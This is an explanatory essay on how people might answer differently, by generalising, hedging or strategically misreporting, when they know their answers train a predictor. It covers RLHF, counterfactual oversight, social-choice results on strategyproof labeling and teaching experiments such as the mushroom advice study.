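# How human instructions change when people know their answers train a predictor

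## How a few human answers come to decide many cases

Many AI systems learn what to do by asking people about a small share of cases and using their answers to predict what they would say about the rest. The learned model that makes these predictions is called the predictor. The overseer is the person or group whose answers define what the system should do, and a labeler is someone, usually paid, who rates, ranks or writes examples for training. Cases sent to the overseer are queried, while unqueried cases are left to the predictor alone. The query rate is the share of all cases that are queried.

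A person who knows that their answers train a predictor has more to think about than the case in front of them, because each answer will also affect cases they will never see. They may answer more broadly or more cautiously than they otherwise would, or try to steer what the system learns.

Suppose an online retailer has an assistant that handles refund requests, and its returns window is 30 days. A customer writes on day 32, and the assistant asks its overseer, the head of customer service, whether to give a refund. She would say yes if her answer affected only this customer. She may answer differently if she knows that her answer trains the assistant.

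### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a predictor of human ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and marked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared. The researchers trained a network, now usually called the reward model, to predict these choices. Meanwhile, they trained the agent's policy, the network that picks its actions, to maximize the reward model's score.

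The step from choices to scores rests on a simple formula. Suppose each clip has a hidden total score, R₁ for the first and R₂ for the second. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The model therefore accounts for mistakes, but not for a person who picks the worse clip on purpose.

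The agents learned from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons). The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. The last stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model alone scored the language model's responses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure spreads the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

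In RLHF, the cases people judge may not resemble the rest. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. The agent's behavior also changes during training. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start, the predictor fitted the agent's early behavior but misjudged its later behavior. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

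### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work, had already proposed an arrangement that deals with this mismatch. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the summary of a $50,000 grant for this arrangement, in which the system's behavior is shaped by what a human operator would have done if involved. Christiano set out the mechanism, described below, in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations.

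1. A case comes up on which the system needs human feedback.
2. The system flips a heavily biased coin. Christiano's example puts the chance of heads at 0.001%.
3. On heads, a person receives the case with its context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. On tails, nobody consults anyone.
4. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and uses that prediction in its decision.

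The system acts on its prediction even in the case that prompted the overseer's answer, so her answer affects what happens only as training data. An overseer who cares only about consequences therefore has little reason to think about the day-32 customer in particular, and should think instead about how her reply will change the predictor.

Christiano's main reason for still consulting people is that a real consultation gives the predictor a concrete event to predict. Weak systems also need the data, and people who never make decisions forget how to make them. When consulted, a person can take hours over a decision that the machine made in a second.

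At a query rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, a retailer that gets 10 million refund requests a year can expect to send its overseer 100 questions. If she spent an hour on each, that would average 0.036 seconds of human attention per request. The crudest possible predictor would average all her answers and apply the average to every request. Each answer would make up a hundredth of that average and so carry the weight of 100,000 requests. This weight doesn't depend on the size of the business. With N decisions and a query rate q, there are qN answers, each with a share of 1/(qN) in an average that covers N decisions, so each answer carries the weight of 1/q decisions.

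Better predictors spread an answer less evenly. If one request in a hundred arrives two days late, the retailer gets 100,000 such requests a year, and the overseer can expect to see one. Her reply is then nearly all the direct evidence about the other 99,999. Pivotality is how much one person's answers determine what the predictor learns, and hers is very high. A contractor on a team of 40 has far less, because the predictor also learns from 39 other people's rankings.

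In some recent systems, a few answers from a single user can influence many later decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor of whether a user would let an assistant share a piece of personal data. It was right 66.9% of the time with no record of the user's past decisions, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved that by 10.8%. *TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's correction of a coding agent into a lasting rule that has a set scope and can be revised later. Its tests relied mainly on simulated users, so it is still unclear how real people would word a correction if they knew it would last.

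### What random querying guarantees

The coin buys a match between cases. Since it has nothing to do with the content of a request, the requests that come up heads follow the same distribution as the ones that come up tails:

P(case | heads) = P(case | tails).

Christiano concludes in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that, as long as the learner cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between training data and test data, so a learner that behaves well in training must also behave well in testing. Ordinary supervised learning lacks this guarantee because developers usually collect the labels in advance and the world then changes. Christiano expected strict randomization to be overkill for most practical purposes, but he valued it as a clean model for extreme cases.

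Even so, the guarantee is about averages. A hundred answers a year are enough to estimate the predictor's overall error rate to within about ten percentage points, but they give almost no information about a type of request that appears once.

More data does not remove a deeper limit. The coin randomizes which cases reach the overseer, but she may still know that her answers train the predictor. The predictor is therefore trained to predict what she would say if asked under this scheme, which can differ from what she would say if only this refund were at stake. Suppose she would pay the day-32 customer but answers no, to stop the assistant from learning that the deadline is soft. An accurate predictor will then refuse thousands of such customers, and every check against her answers will show it performing perfectly, because those answers include her attempt to steer it.

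This casts doubt on one of Christiano's claims. He argues that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from the predictor or from something that would also have gone wrong under human oversight. The refused refund is neither kind of failure if "human oversight" means a person deciding each case on its own, because that person would have paid. The claim holds only if the overseer answers the same way when training the predictor as when deciding a case directly, which is uncertain.

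Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds the condition that the predictor's output must have no causal influence on the label. This stops a forecast from making itself come true, but it doesn't stop the overseer from fitting her answer to what she expects the predictor to learn, because she can do that without ever seeing a prediction.

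Such an answer may still be right. Paying one late customer costs the retailer little, while paying 100,000 may teach customers to ignore the deadline. If the assistant had asked what the policy should be, "no" might be her sincere and better-considered view. But the assistant asked about one customer, and a bare "no" doesn't show which question she answered.

### General, hedged and strategic answers

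Knowing that an answer will generalize to other cases could change it in three ways. The refund request illustrates each, alongside the answer she would give if she were deciding only that case.

| Answer | What the overseer writes |
|---|---|
| One-off | "Yes, pay it." |
| General | "Pay whenever the request is less than a week late and the item is unopened. Keeping the customer is worth more than the item." |
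| Hedged | "Pay this one, since the courier lost a day. If the item cost more than $200, or the customer has been late before, ask me again." |
| Strategic | "No." (She would pay this customer, but wants the assistant to learn a firm deadline.) |

A general answer states a rule, reason or value that covers more than the case in question. Researchers can count such statements in free text, or check how many new cases the answer settles as the overseer would. Counting is easier when participants choose from fixed options. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) had participants advise tourists on picking mushrooms, either by telling them to take a particular mushroom or by describing what a feature such as blue is worth. The share of descriptions indicates how general the advice was, though participants chose their wording from menus. Wu and colleagues offered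 four buttons: share always, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share. On average, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so a little under half of their decisions also covered future cases. All of them believed they were training an assistant, so there is no baseline from people who did not.

A hedged answer contains conditions, exceptions, expressed uncertainty or a request to be asked again. The "ask next time" buttons record requests to be asked again, and a coder can count the other hedges in free text. Whether a hedge has any effect depends on the training procedure. Christiano and colleagues excluded every pair of clips that a person declared incomparable from the database, so that form of doubt never reached the reward model. Under counterfactual oversight, a request to be asked again also has little effect, because a random draw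 decides whether a person is asked, with a probability of one in 100,000.

An answer is strategic if it differs from the person's own view of the case and the person chose it for its effect on what the system learns. Detecting this requires measuring both the answer and the view. Researchers can measure the view by asking a comparison group to judge the same case when nothing will learn from it, or by asking the same person in private. A difference between the answer and the view doesn't establish the motive. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. They report that people changed their behavior to instill desired routines in an AI. But according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training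 AI*, the researchers had not asked about motives, and Kool acknowledged that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences." Strategy would be better supported if answers shifted with the number of unqueried cases, or with the person's pivotality, in the direction that formal models of misreporting predict.

People do not always answer strategically when they could. In the mushroom task, an exaggerated description, such as saying spots were worth +2 when they were worth +1, would have led a listener who took it at face value to make better choices. Participants regularly chose the true description instead, even though it was less effective.

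The labels can overlap because "general" and "hedged" describe what an answer contains, while "strategic" describes how it relates to the person's own view. If an overseer would gladly pay the late refund in question but answers "Never pay late refunds," the answer is both general and strategic.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would ask two groups of people for free-form answers to the same cases, drawn at random from a stream. One group would know that their answers will decide the remaining cases, while the other would believe that each answer decides only the case in front of them. A limited search found no such experiment.

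The closest match is *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). Subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing how they like to choose. They knew that both would guide an AI agent acting for them on new lotteries. The agent made three of the four sets of decisions that could determine their bonus. Across 267 subjects, an agent with only the past choices matched 74% of a subject's later decisions, compared with 71% for an agent with only the written prompt and 65% for one with no information about the subject. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written prompt. When an AI wrote the prompt from the same 13 choices, the figure was 73%, so much of the shortfall came from people having trouble putting their preferences into words. A general instruction therefore does not necessarily help a predictor more than a few individual answers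 do.

Ellis and Huang compared two channels of communication, but they had no group of subjects who chose or wrote without knowing that their answers would be generalized, so the design cannot show how that knowledge affected either channel. The 13 cases were also a fixed set, about as numerous as the decisions they informed, which is far from one answer in 100,000. In the second half of the experiment, subjects made their own choices without being told that these would serve as the benchmark, so that nobody would choose to match their own prompt. This suggests that Ellis and Huang took the problem seriously. But the second set of lotteries differed from the first and always came later, so comparing the halves would not isolate the effect of knowing.

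A proper test may need a third group, made up of people who are told that a system predicts their answers but does not learn from them. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice in five rounds while an AI predicted what they would do. Their behavior diverged according to what the AI kept predicting, even though it did not update its predictions during the task. Being predicted can evidently change what people do even when nothing is learning from them, so comparing only informed and uninformed people would mix that effect with any wish to teach the predictor.

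For now the evidence is mostly indirect. In the mushroom task, people knew how widely their advice would apply but were limited to fixed phrases. The ultimatum game compared people who were told their answers would train a predictor with people who weren't, but they could only accept or reject offers. Paid labelers train real systems, but they follow written guidelines that partly determine their answers before they see a case.

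## Formal models of when misreporting or hedging pays

Without a direct experiment, one can still work out what an informed overseer would answer if she cared only about the results. These models give the direction, and roughly the amount, that an answer should shift when it trains a predictor. They don't show whether real people shift their answers that way.

### Overshooting to move a slow learner

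Suppose the retailer's overseer rates how lenient the assistant should be with late customers, on a scale from 0 to 10, and she wants 6. In queried cases, the assistant uses her answer, a, exactly. In unqueried cases, it starts from a prior (an initial estimate) of 2 and moves only halfway to her answer, so its leniency is 0.5a + 1. This is an invented illustration, not a published result.

An honest 6 would leave the unqueried cases at 4. If the harm grows with the square of the distance from 6, and q is the query rate, the average loss is

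q(a − 6)² + (1 − q)(0.5a + 1 − 6)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best answer:

a = (10 + 14q) / (1 + 3q).

| Query rate | Best answer | Leniency in unqueried cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | (none) |
| 50% | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 8.77 | 5.38 |
| 0.1% | 9.98 | 5.99 |

Overshooting does damage only in the queried cases, so the rarer those cases are, the more a person gains by overshooting. The model of speakers in the mushroom study has a similar trade-off, with a horizon that sets how much weight later choices get. Under counterfactual oversight, overshooting does no damage even in queried cases, because the system acts on its prediction there too. The best answer is then 10 at any query rate.

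The incentive to exaggerate weakens as the overseer gives more answers. A learner that moves halfway after one answer gives its prior the same weight as one answer. If that weight stays fixed, the learner predicts (2 + na)/(n + 1) after n identical answers, and when queries are rare the best answer is 6 + 4/n. That is 10 for a single answer, 7 for four and 6.04 for a hundred. An overseer who answers 100 questions a year therefore has almost no reason to exaggerate her general leniency. The incentive is strongest in unusual cases where she expects only one question, such as a request that is two days late.

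Real training often includes a similar pull toward a starting point. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, modeled a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups. Each group reports how much it values each possible response, and training maximizes the total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Sun and colleagues proved that a group that sees some value in every response, but doesn't value them all equally, can do better than reporting truthfully by understating the value of its least favorite response, whatever the other groups report.

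An example with one group shows why. Two responses start out equally likely, and the group values them at 1 and 0.5. With a standard KL divergence penalty of strength 0.5, the trained model gives the better response 73% of the time if the group reports honestly. If the group instead reports the worse response's value as 0, the figure rises to 88%.

Exaggerated evidence can also leave a learner with a true belief. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, considered a teacher who knows the truth and exactly how the learner learns. In one example, the learner must decide which of two bell curves, centered at −0.25 and 0.25, generated the data. The correct answer is the left one. A typical data point from that curve, −0.25, raises the learner's confidence in it from 50% to 56%, while a data point at −3 raises it to 95%. The teacher should therefore use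 the most extreme examples allowed. Unlike Zhu's teacher, an overseer who answers random queries can't choose the examples, only her answers.

These results depend on the overseer knowing how the predictor learns. If she answers 9.98 and the predictor copies answers exactly, it applies 9.98 everywhere, for a loss of about 16 per case. An honest answer of 6 would produce no loss with that predictor, and a loss of only 4 per case with the slow one. If she thinks the two predictors are equally likely, and queries are rare, her best answer falls to 6.8. (The formula above still works, with the probability of a copier in place of the query rate.) Even a 10% chance of a copier lowers her best answer to 8.77.

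These predictors are literal learners, which treat each answer as what the person actually wants. A pragmatic learner also models why the person chose that answer, so it could interpret a 10 as an exaggerated 6. But it would then interpret an honest 6 as an exaggerated 4, so an overseer who wants 6 would have to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

### When a hedge is worth its cost

Overshooting pays a lone overseer only because the learner under-reacts. Hedging can pay even when the learner does exactly what she says.

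Suppose she is about to write "Pay whenever the request is less than a week late." The rule has exceptions, such as customers who return used goods. Let s be the share of exceptions, L the loss each time the assistant wrongly pays one, and c the cost per request of adding a condition and checking it. The unqualified rule costs sL per unqueried case and the hedge costs c, so hedging pays if

sL > c.

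Suppose 2% of requests are exceptions, each exception causes a $100 loss under the unqualified rule, and checking a request costs $1. The unqualified rule then costs $2 per request on average, and the hedged rule costs $1. If one answer applies to 100,000 requests, hedging saves $100,000.

In the queried case, the hedge adds a dollar of cost and prevents no loss, because the overseer can already see whether this customer is an exception. If the retailer pays for the check on every request, hedging saves money only when (1 − q)sL > c, which here means a query rate below 50%. An overseer who knows that her answer will generalize should therefore hedge more than one deciding a single case, even if both are equally sure about the current customer.

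The break-even share of exceptions is c/L, or 1% in this example. If each mistake cost $10,000, it would be worth adding a condition for exceptions as rare as one in 10,000. The saving also depends on how well the predictor applies the condition. If it catches only half of the exceptions, the condition saves $1 and costs $1.

If the overseer instead tells the assistant to ask her again about exceptions, the cost is her time. Suppose the assistant can't tell exceptions from similar-looking requests, so it refers 5% of all requests to her, and each referral takes $50 of her time. The referrals then cost an average of $2.50 per request, more than the $2 of losses they prevent.

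A form with only "yes" and "no" buttons rules out hedging, which can lead an otherwise honest overseer to answer strategically. Suppose that refusing an ordinary late customer costs the retailer $1.50 in goodwill. If this customer were the only one, the overseer would pay. As a policy, however, "yes" costs $2 per request and "no" costs $1.47 (98% of $1.50), so she refuses. Adding a condition to her answer would have cost only $1 and let her pay this customer.

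### Averages, medians and the limits of voting rules

When labelers disagree about what the system should do, each may have a reason to exaggerate, even if the predictor accurately learns the combined result. Suppose four labelers rate a response 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a fifth thinks it deserves a 6. If the system learns the average, her honest rating gives 4.4. Reporting 10 raises the average to 5.2, which halves its distance from her view. If the system learns the median, the result is 4 whether she reports 6 or 10.

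*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an evaluator who reports a lower rating than they believe is right. Two evaluators give a response a 6, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

The median is strategyproof here, meaning that honesty is each labeler's best choice whatever the others report. A labeler whose rating is above the median can change the median only by reporting a rating below it, which moves the median further from what she wants. Conitzer and colleagues, drawing on a 1980 result by the economist Hervé Moulin, add the condition that each labeler must care only about how close the median is to her own rating.

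If all five labelers in the first example try to steer the average, their reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and none of them can then gain by changing their report. The average is 4, close to the 4.4 that honest reports would give, but the labelers now look sharply divided when their views actually range from 3 to 6. Anyone who uses these labels to study disagreement, or to predict what individual people think, will reach wrong conclusions.

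Members of a larger team each have less to gain from misreporting. In a team of 40, changing a 6 to a 10 moves the average by only 0.1. In theory this is still worth doing if lying has no downside, but experiments are needed to show whether people respond to such a small influence.

Medians work when the options lie on a line, but choices among several different responses usually have no such order. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s applies to these choices. It covers any voting rule that picks one winner from everyone's rankings without using chance, provided that voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one particular voter's favorite always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey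 of machine-learned rules for combining preferences, notes that the theorem also applies to learned rules.

The theorem guarantees only that such situations exist, so a rule can be manipulable in theory and still hard to exploit in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to the median when people want a result close to their own rating, because they then can't hold every possible ranking of the results. It doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options because it requires at least three.

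Labelers in RLHF can gain by misreporting their preferences, even though they usually compare only two responses at a time. The reward model generalizes from each comparison, so a choice between two responses also changes the scores of responses that weren't in the comparison. A labeler can therefore vote against a response she likes in order to lower the score of one outside the comparison.

### What one strategic labeler can do to RLHF

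Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyzed when misreporting pays for labelers with conflicting preferences. In their model, every response has a list of known features, and each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. An honest labeler compares responses according to her true weights, with some random error. A strategic labeler picks false weights and answers as if they were her own. All labelers care about how the trained system behaves.

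Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that labelers can manipulate two existing methods designed for people with diverse preferences. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, uses cautious estimates to seek the highest total reward across labelers. Their counterexample uses two labelers and two responses with two features, here called brevity and politeness. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness.

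| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeler's reward if she claims to dislike politeness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, the system chooses A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes brevity, the system chooses B, and her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

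The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible. The same lie also works here when the second labeler cares equally about both features. By claiming that A is worth nothing to her, the first labeler makes herself look like the worst-off labeler.

A single strategic labeler can also do a lot of damage. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, all labelers but one want response A, and the remaining one gets a tiny benefit from response B. B also has a feature that nobody cares about, but this labeler claims to care about it as strongly as the model permits. The system then switches to B, and the group loses almost all of its benefit.

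The example is extreme because each of the other labelers' preferences is so weak that together they only just match one person's strongest permitted report. A lone liar would have much less power over a group whose members cared strongly. But it is realistic to include a feature that nobody cares about. Honest labelers have no reason to express a strong view on it, so their reports do little to outweigh the lie.

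### What it costs to make honesty the best policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labelers, any strategyproof RLHF method (one that removes every incentive to lie) can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total reward. With 40 labelers, that limit is 2.5%.

The proof turns a training problem into an election, with one feature for each possible response so that labelers can hold any ranking. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method without randomness must either always follow one labeler or never choose among more than two responses. Following one labeler goes badly if everyone else considers her favorite worthless and all labelers, including her, value another response almost as much as their own favorites. An extension of the theorem covers randomized methods.

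Their proposed remedy gives up a little honesty in return for better results. It is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's answers), and it works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from her own comparisons.
2. Work out the range of weights that her answers leave plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, allowing for those ranges.
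4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of the plausible medians.

Lying can still pay, but the most a labeler can gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons she makes. Four times as many comparisons cut the limit in half. The price is a shortfall from the best possible policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the options, the shortfall is at most

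√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term reflects the difference between a median and an average. The second comes from errors in estimating each labeler's weights, and it grows with the number of labelers. If a developer doubles that number, each labeler has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, or eight times as many labels in total. These are upper limits, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

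The guarantee rests on demanding assumptions. The developer must know the relevant features, rewards must be weighted sums of them, and each labeler's comparisons must cover the full range of policies that a lie could bring about. The system must also be able to adjust every feature independently, for example by making responses briefer without making them less polite. The guarantee doesn't cover the brevity and politeness example that demonstrated the problem, because responses there could become briefer only by becoming less polite.

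The claim that the first term vanishes as the team grows is also doubtful. It relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen when opinion is skewed. Suppose 70% of people slightly dislike a feature (weight −0.1) and 30% strongly want it (weight 1). The average is 0.23, so including the feature would raise total reward. But the median stays at −0.1 however many labelers join, so the system leaves the feature out.

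Newer work suggests that ordinary RLHF may be less vulnerable than this implies. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*) analyzed training that pools all labels without recording who gave them, and found that its vulnerability depends on how noisy the labels are.

When labels are noisy, a labeler always gains by overstating a preference. Under the standard formula, a labeler who scores one response a point above another should choose it only 73% of the time, but she gets more of what she wants by choosing it every time. On a team of 40 who label equally often, this raises her favorite's share of the pooled labels by about 0.7 percentage points. If everyone already chooses their preferred response every time, no one can exaggerate further, and RLHF becomes strategyproof. The trained model's output then matches,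 on average, the result of picking a labeler at random for each request and using that person's choice.

Consistently picking the response one prefers counts as manipulation here only because the model uses a labeler's inconsistency to estimate how strongly she feels. Doing so hardly seems like lying, and someone who follows the incentive might just think she is being careful.

The result requires training comparisons to follow the same distribution as those the system later faces, which random querying provides. It also assumes that the deployed model chooses between responses at random, using the learned probabilities. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues studied instead select whatever maximizes an objective, so a small change in reported strength can reverse the outcome. This difference helps explain why the two analyses reach different conclusions.

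Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested how much welfare strategyproof rules lose on real choices. In theory, following a randomly chosen person can lose almost all of the best possible total welfare, for example when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The researchers fitted preferences to choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In each case, following a random person lost only a limited part of that total. The severe loss in the 1/k result therefore didn't appear in these four datasets, although the researchers had to assume that the recorded choices were sincere.

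Payments can also make honesty the best choice. Sun and colleagues have each group pay for the loss that its report causes the others. They tested this on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with reward models standing in for the groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by shifting its reported preferences away from the other group's. With payments, honesty did best in every setting they reported. Calculating the exact payments takes one extra training run per group, though the paper offers approximations that need less computation. The scheme might suit hospitals that share a model, but charging paid labelers for their opinions seems impractical.

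*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who want influence or pay and don't care about the final model. Suppose a worker thinks a road has a 60% chance of being congested. In one of the paper's examples, the platform gives her a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the truth (1 for congested, 0 for clear), half that if it is within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Her expected weight is 0.3 if she honestly reports 0.6, but 0.6 if she reports 0.8.

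Hao and Duan instead reduce each worker's weight in proportion to her squared error. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 then has an expected squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.28 if she reports 0.8, so exaggerating no longer helps her. The platform also learns over time which workers to trust, which it can't do by taking the median. Hao and Duan proved that the median keeps losing accuracy relative to the best worker even when everyone is honest.

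This approach works only if the platform eventually learns the right answer. It can check traffic reports against road sensors, but it has no similar way to check how lenient a retailer should be. A platform can instead reward workers for agreeing with each other, but Hao and Duan showed that a common method of this kind encourages people to side with the majority whatever they believe.

### How much a strategic labeler has to know

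Some kinds of misreporting require very little knowledge. A labeler who wants a higher average can report a higher number without knowing what anyone else said, a strategy familiar to anyone who has haggled over a price. In Sun and colleagues' model, groups can gain by understating the value of their least favorite response, whatever the others report.

More elaborate lies can easily go wrong. Suppose that in the brevity and politeness example, the second labeler cares only a tenth as much about politeness. Add a response C that is rude and long-winded, scoring 0 on brevity and −1 on politeness. Honest labels would now produce B, the first labeler's favorite, and give her 0.75. If she pretends to dislike politeness, C wins and she gets nothing. To know whether the lie would help, she would need to know the other labeler's preferences and which responses the system might give.

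Zhu calls it a strong assumption that the teacher knows how the learner learns, and suggests that the teacher could instead probe the learner with tests. Experience might also make up for missing knowledge. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes research on repeated auctions in which bidders learned to exploit a seller who kept adapting to their bids, without fully knowing how the seller adapted. But bidders see how each auction turns out, while a labeler who never sees the model her answers helped train gets no comparable feedback.

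Withholding information from labelers is an unreliable defense against manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues accept that labelers may have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know the voting rule or one another's preferences, but they compare relying on this to security through obscurity in computing. Efforts to get better labels can also reveal the withheld information. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labelers how the system currently behaves, so that they have realistic beliefs about what it can do when they judge it. One version repeats this throughout training, which may also show labelers how their preferences influence what the system learns. That knowledge could help honest labelers give more useful answers, but it could also help strategic ones work out how far to exaggerate.

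Whether people misreport depends on their motives as well as their knowledge. The retailer's overseer will be affected by what her assistant does, so it makes sense to model her as caring about the outcome. A contractor may never use the system and may care mainly about getting more work. Hao and Duan cite findings that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get access to better-paid jobs. These findings are good evidence that people misreport for money, but little evidence about whether they would do so to steer a model.

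These models all assume that people know what they want before anyone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labelers' answers often express no genuine preference, especially on complex questions about values. An overseer with no settled view has no true rating to exaggerate, and may be forming an opinion as she answers.

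## Experiments on how people teach a learner that must generalize

In laboratory teaching tasks, researchers tell participants what is valuable before they start, so the participants already have settled answers. If they then behave differently when someone will learn from them, the learner is the likely reason. The tasks are small and artificial, but they provide the most direct evidence that people give more general answers to a learner that must act alone.

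### Why the best advice depends on the horizon

In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues gave each color and pattern a fixed value. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots are worth 1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. A mushroom's value is the sum of the two, so a spotted green one is worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. Only the guide knows these values. The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch of three, and may then visit other patches that the guide never sees.

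The guide can give only one instruction or one description. An instruction names an action, such as taking the spotted red mushroom, while a description states the value of one feature. Both are instructions in everyday English, but only the description is general. A tourist who takes the guide literally follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, he assumes nothing about the other features and usually takes the mushroom that now looks best.

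The horizon, H, is the number of mushrooms the tourist will pick in total. The guide in the model looks for the advice with the highest

(1/H) × present value + (1 − 1/H) × future value.

Present value is what the tourist can expect to gain from the patch in view. Future value is his average gain across all 84 possible patches.

Suppose the patch in view has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). This patch is invented, but the mushroom values and the tourist's behavior match the paper.

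| Advice | This patch | Average patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is perfect for this patch but nearly useless afterwards, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. If one more patch follows, the best advice is to warn about blue mushrooms. That warning rules out the worst mushroom in this patch and also helps in the next one.

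At a horizon of four, the best advice is about green, even though this patch has no green mushrooms. The tourist has to pick at random here and can expect to lose a little, but about three-quarters of all patches contain a green mushroom. Knowing to look for green is more useful than knowing to avoid blue, because a tourist who only avoids blue still can't tell green from red. The paper's example follows the same sequence, from the spotted red mushroom to blue and then to green.

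When one answer in 100,000 comes from a person, H is about 100,000, and the case in front of her has a weight of 0.00001. Under the model, the retailer's overseer should answer a question about a late refund with whatever single fact would help the assistant most, even if that fact is about damaged goods and has nothing to do with this customer. Such an odd reply makes sense only because the guide in the model speaks once, to a learner who knows nothing. An overseer who answers 100 questions a year can keep each answer to the question asked.

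At short horizons, instructions become more useful relative to naming a single feature when the patch contains more mushrooms, because an instruction can always single out the best mushroom and one feature often can't.

### What the guides chose

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each advised 28 tourists. Participants saw each tourist's itinerary, which was the patch in view followed by zero, one or three unknown patches (a horizon of one, two or four). They chose their advice from drop-down menus that allowed nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They never found out how the tourists did, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help.

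Participants gave 1,569 descriptions (57%) and 1,203 instructions (43%). They favored instructions when the tourist was visiting a single patch and descriptions when he was going on to others. The paper reports that 93 of the 99 participants used both.

Most of the change came with the first unseen patch. The mix of advice shifted sharply between horizons of one and two (a chi-squared statistic of 336) and only slightly between two and four (40, with p = 0.04). People may respond much more to whether their advice must apply to unseen cases than to how many there are. But the theory also predicts that most of the switch to descriptions comes early, so results at these horizons can't show whether people would treat 100,000 unseen cases differently from three.

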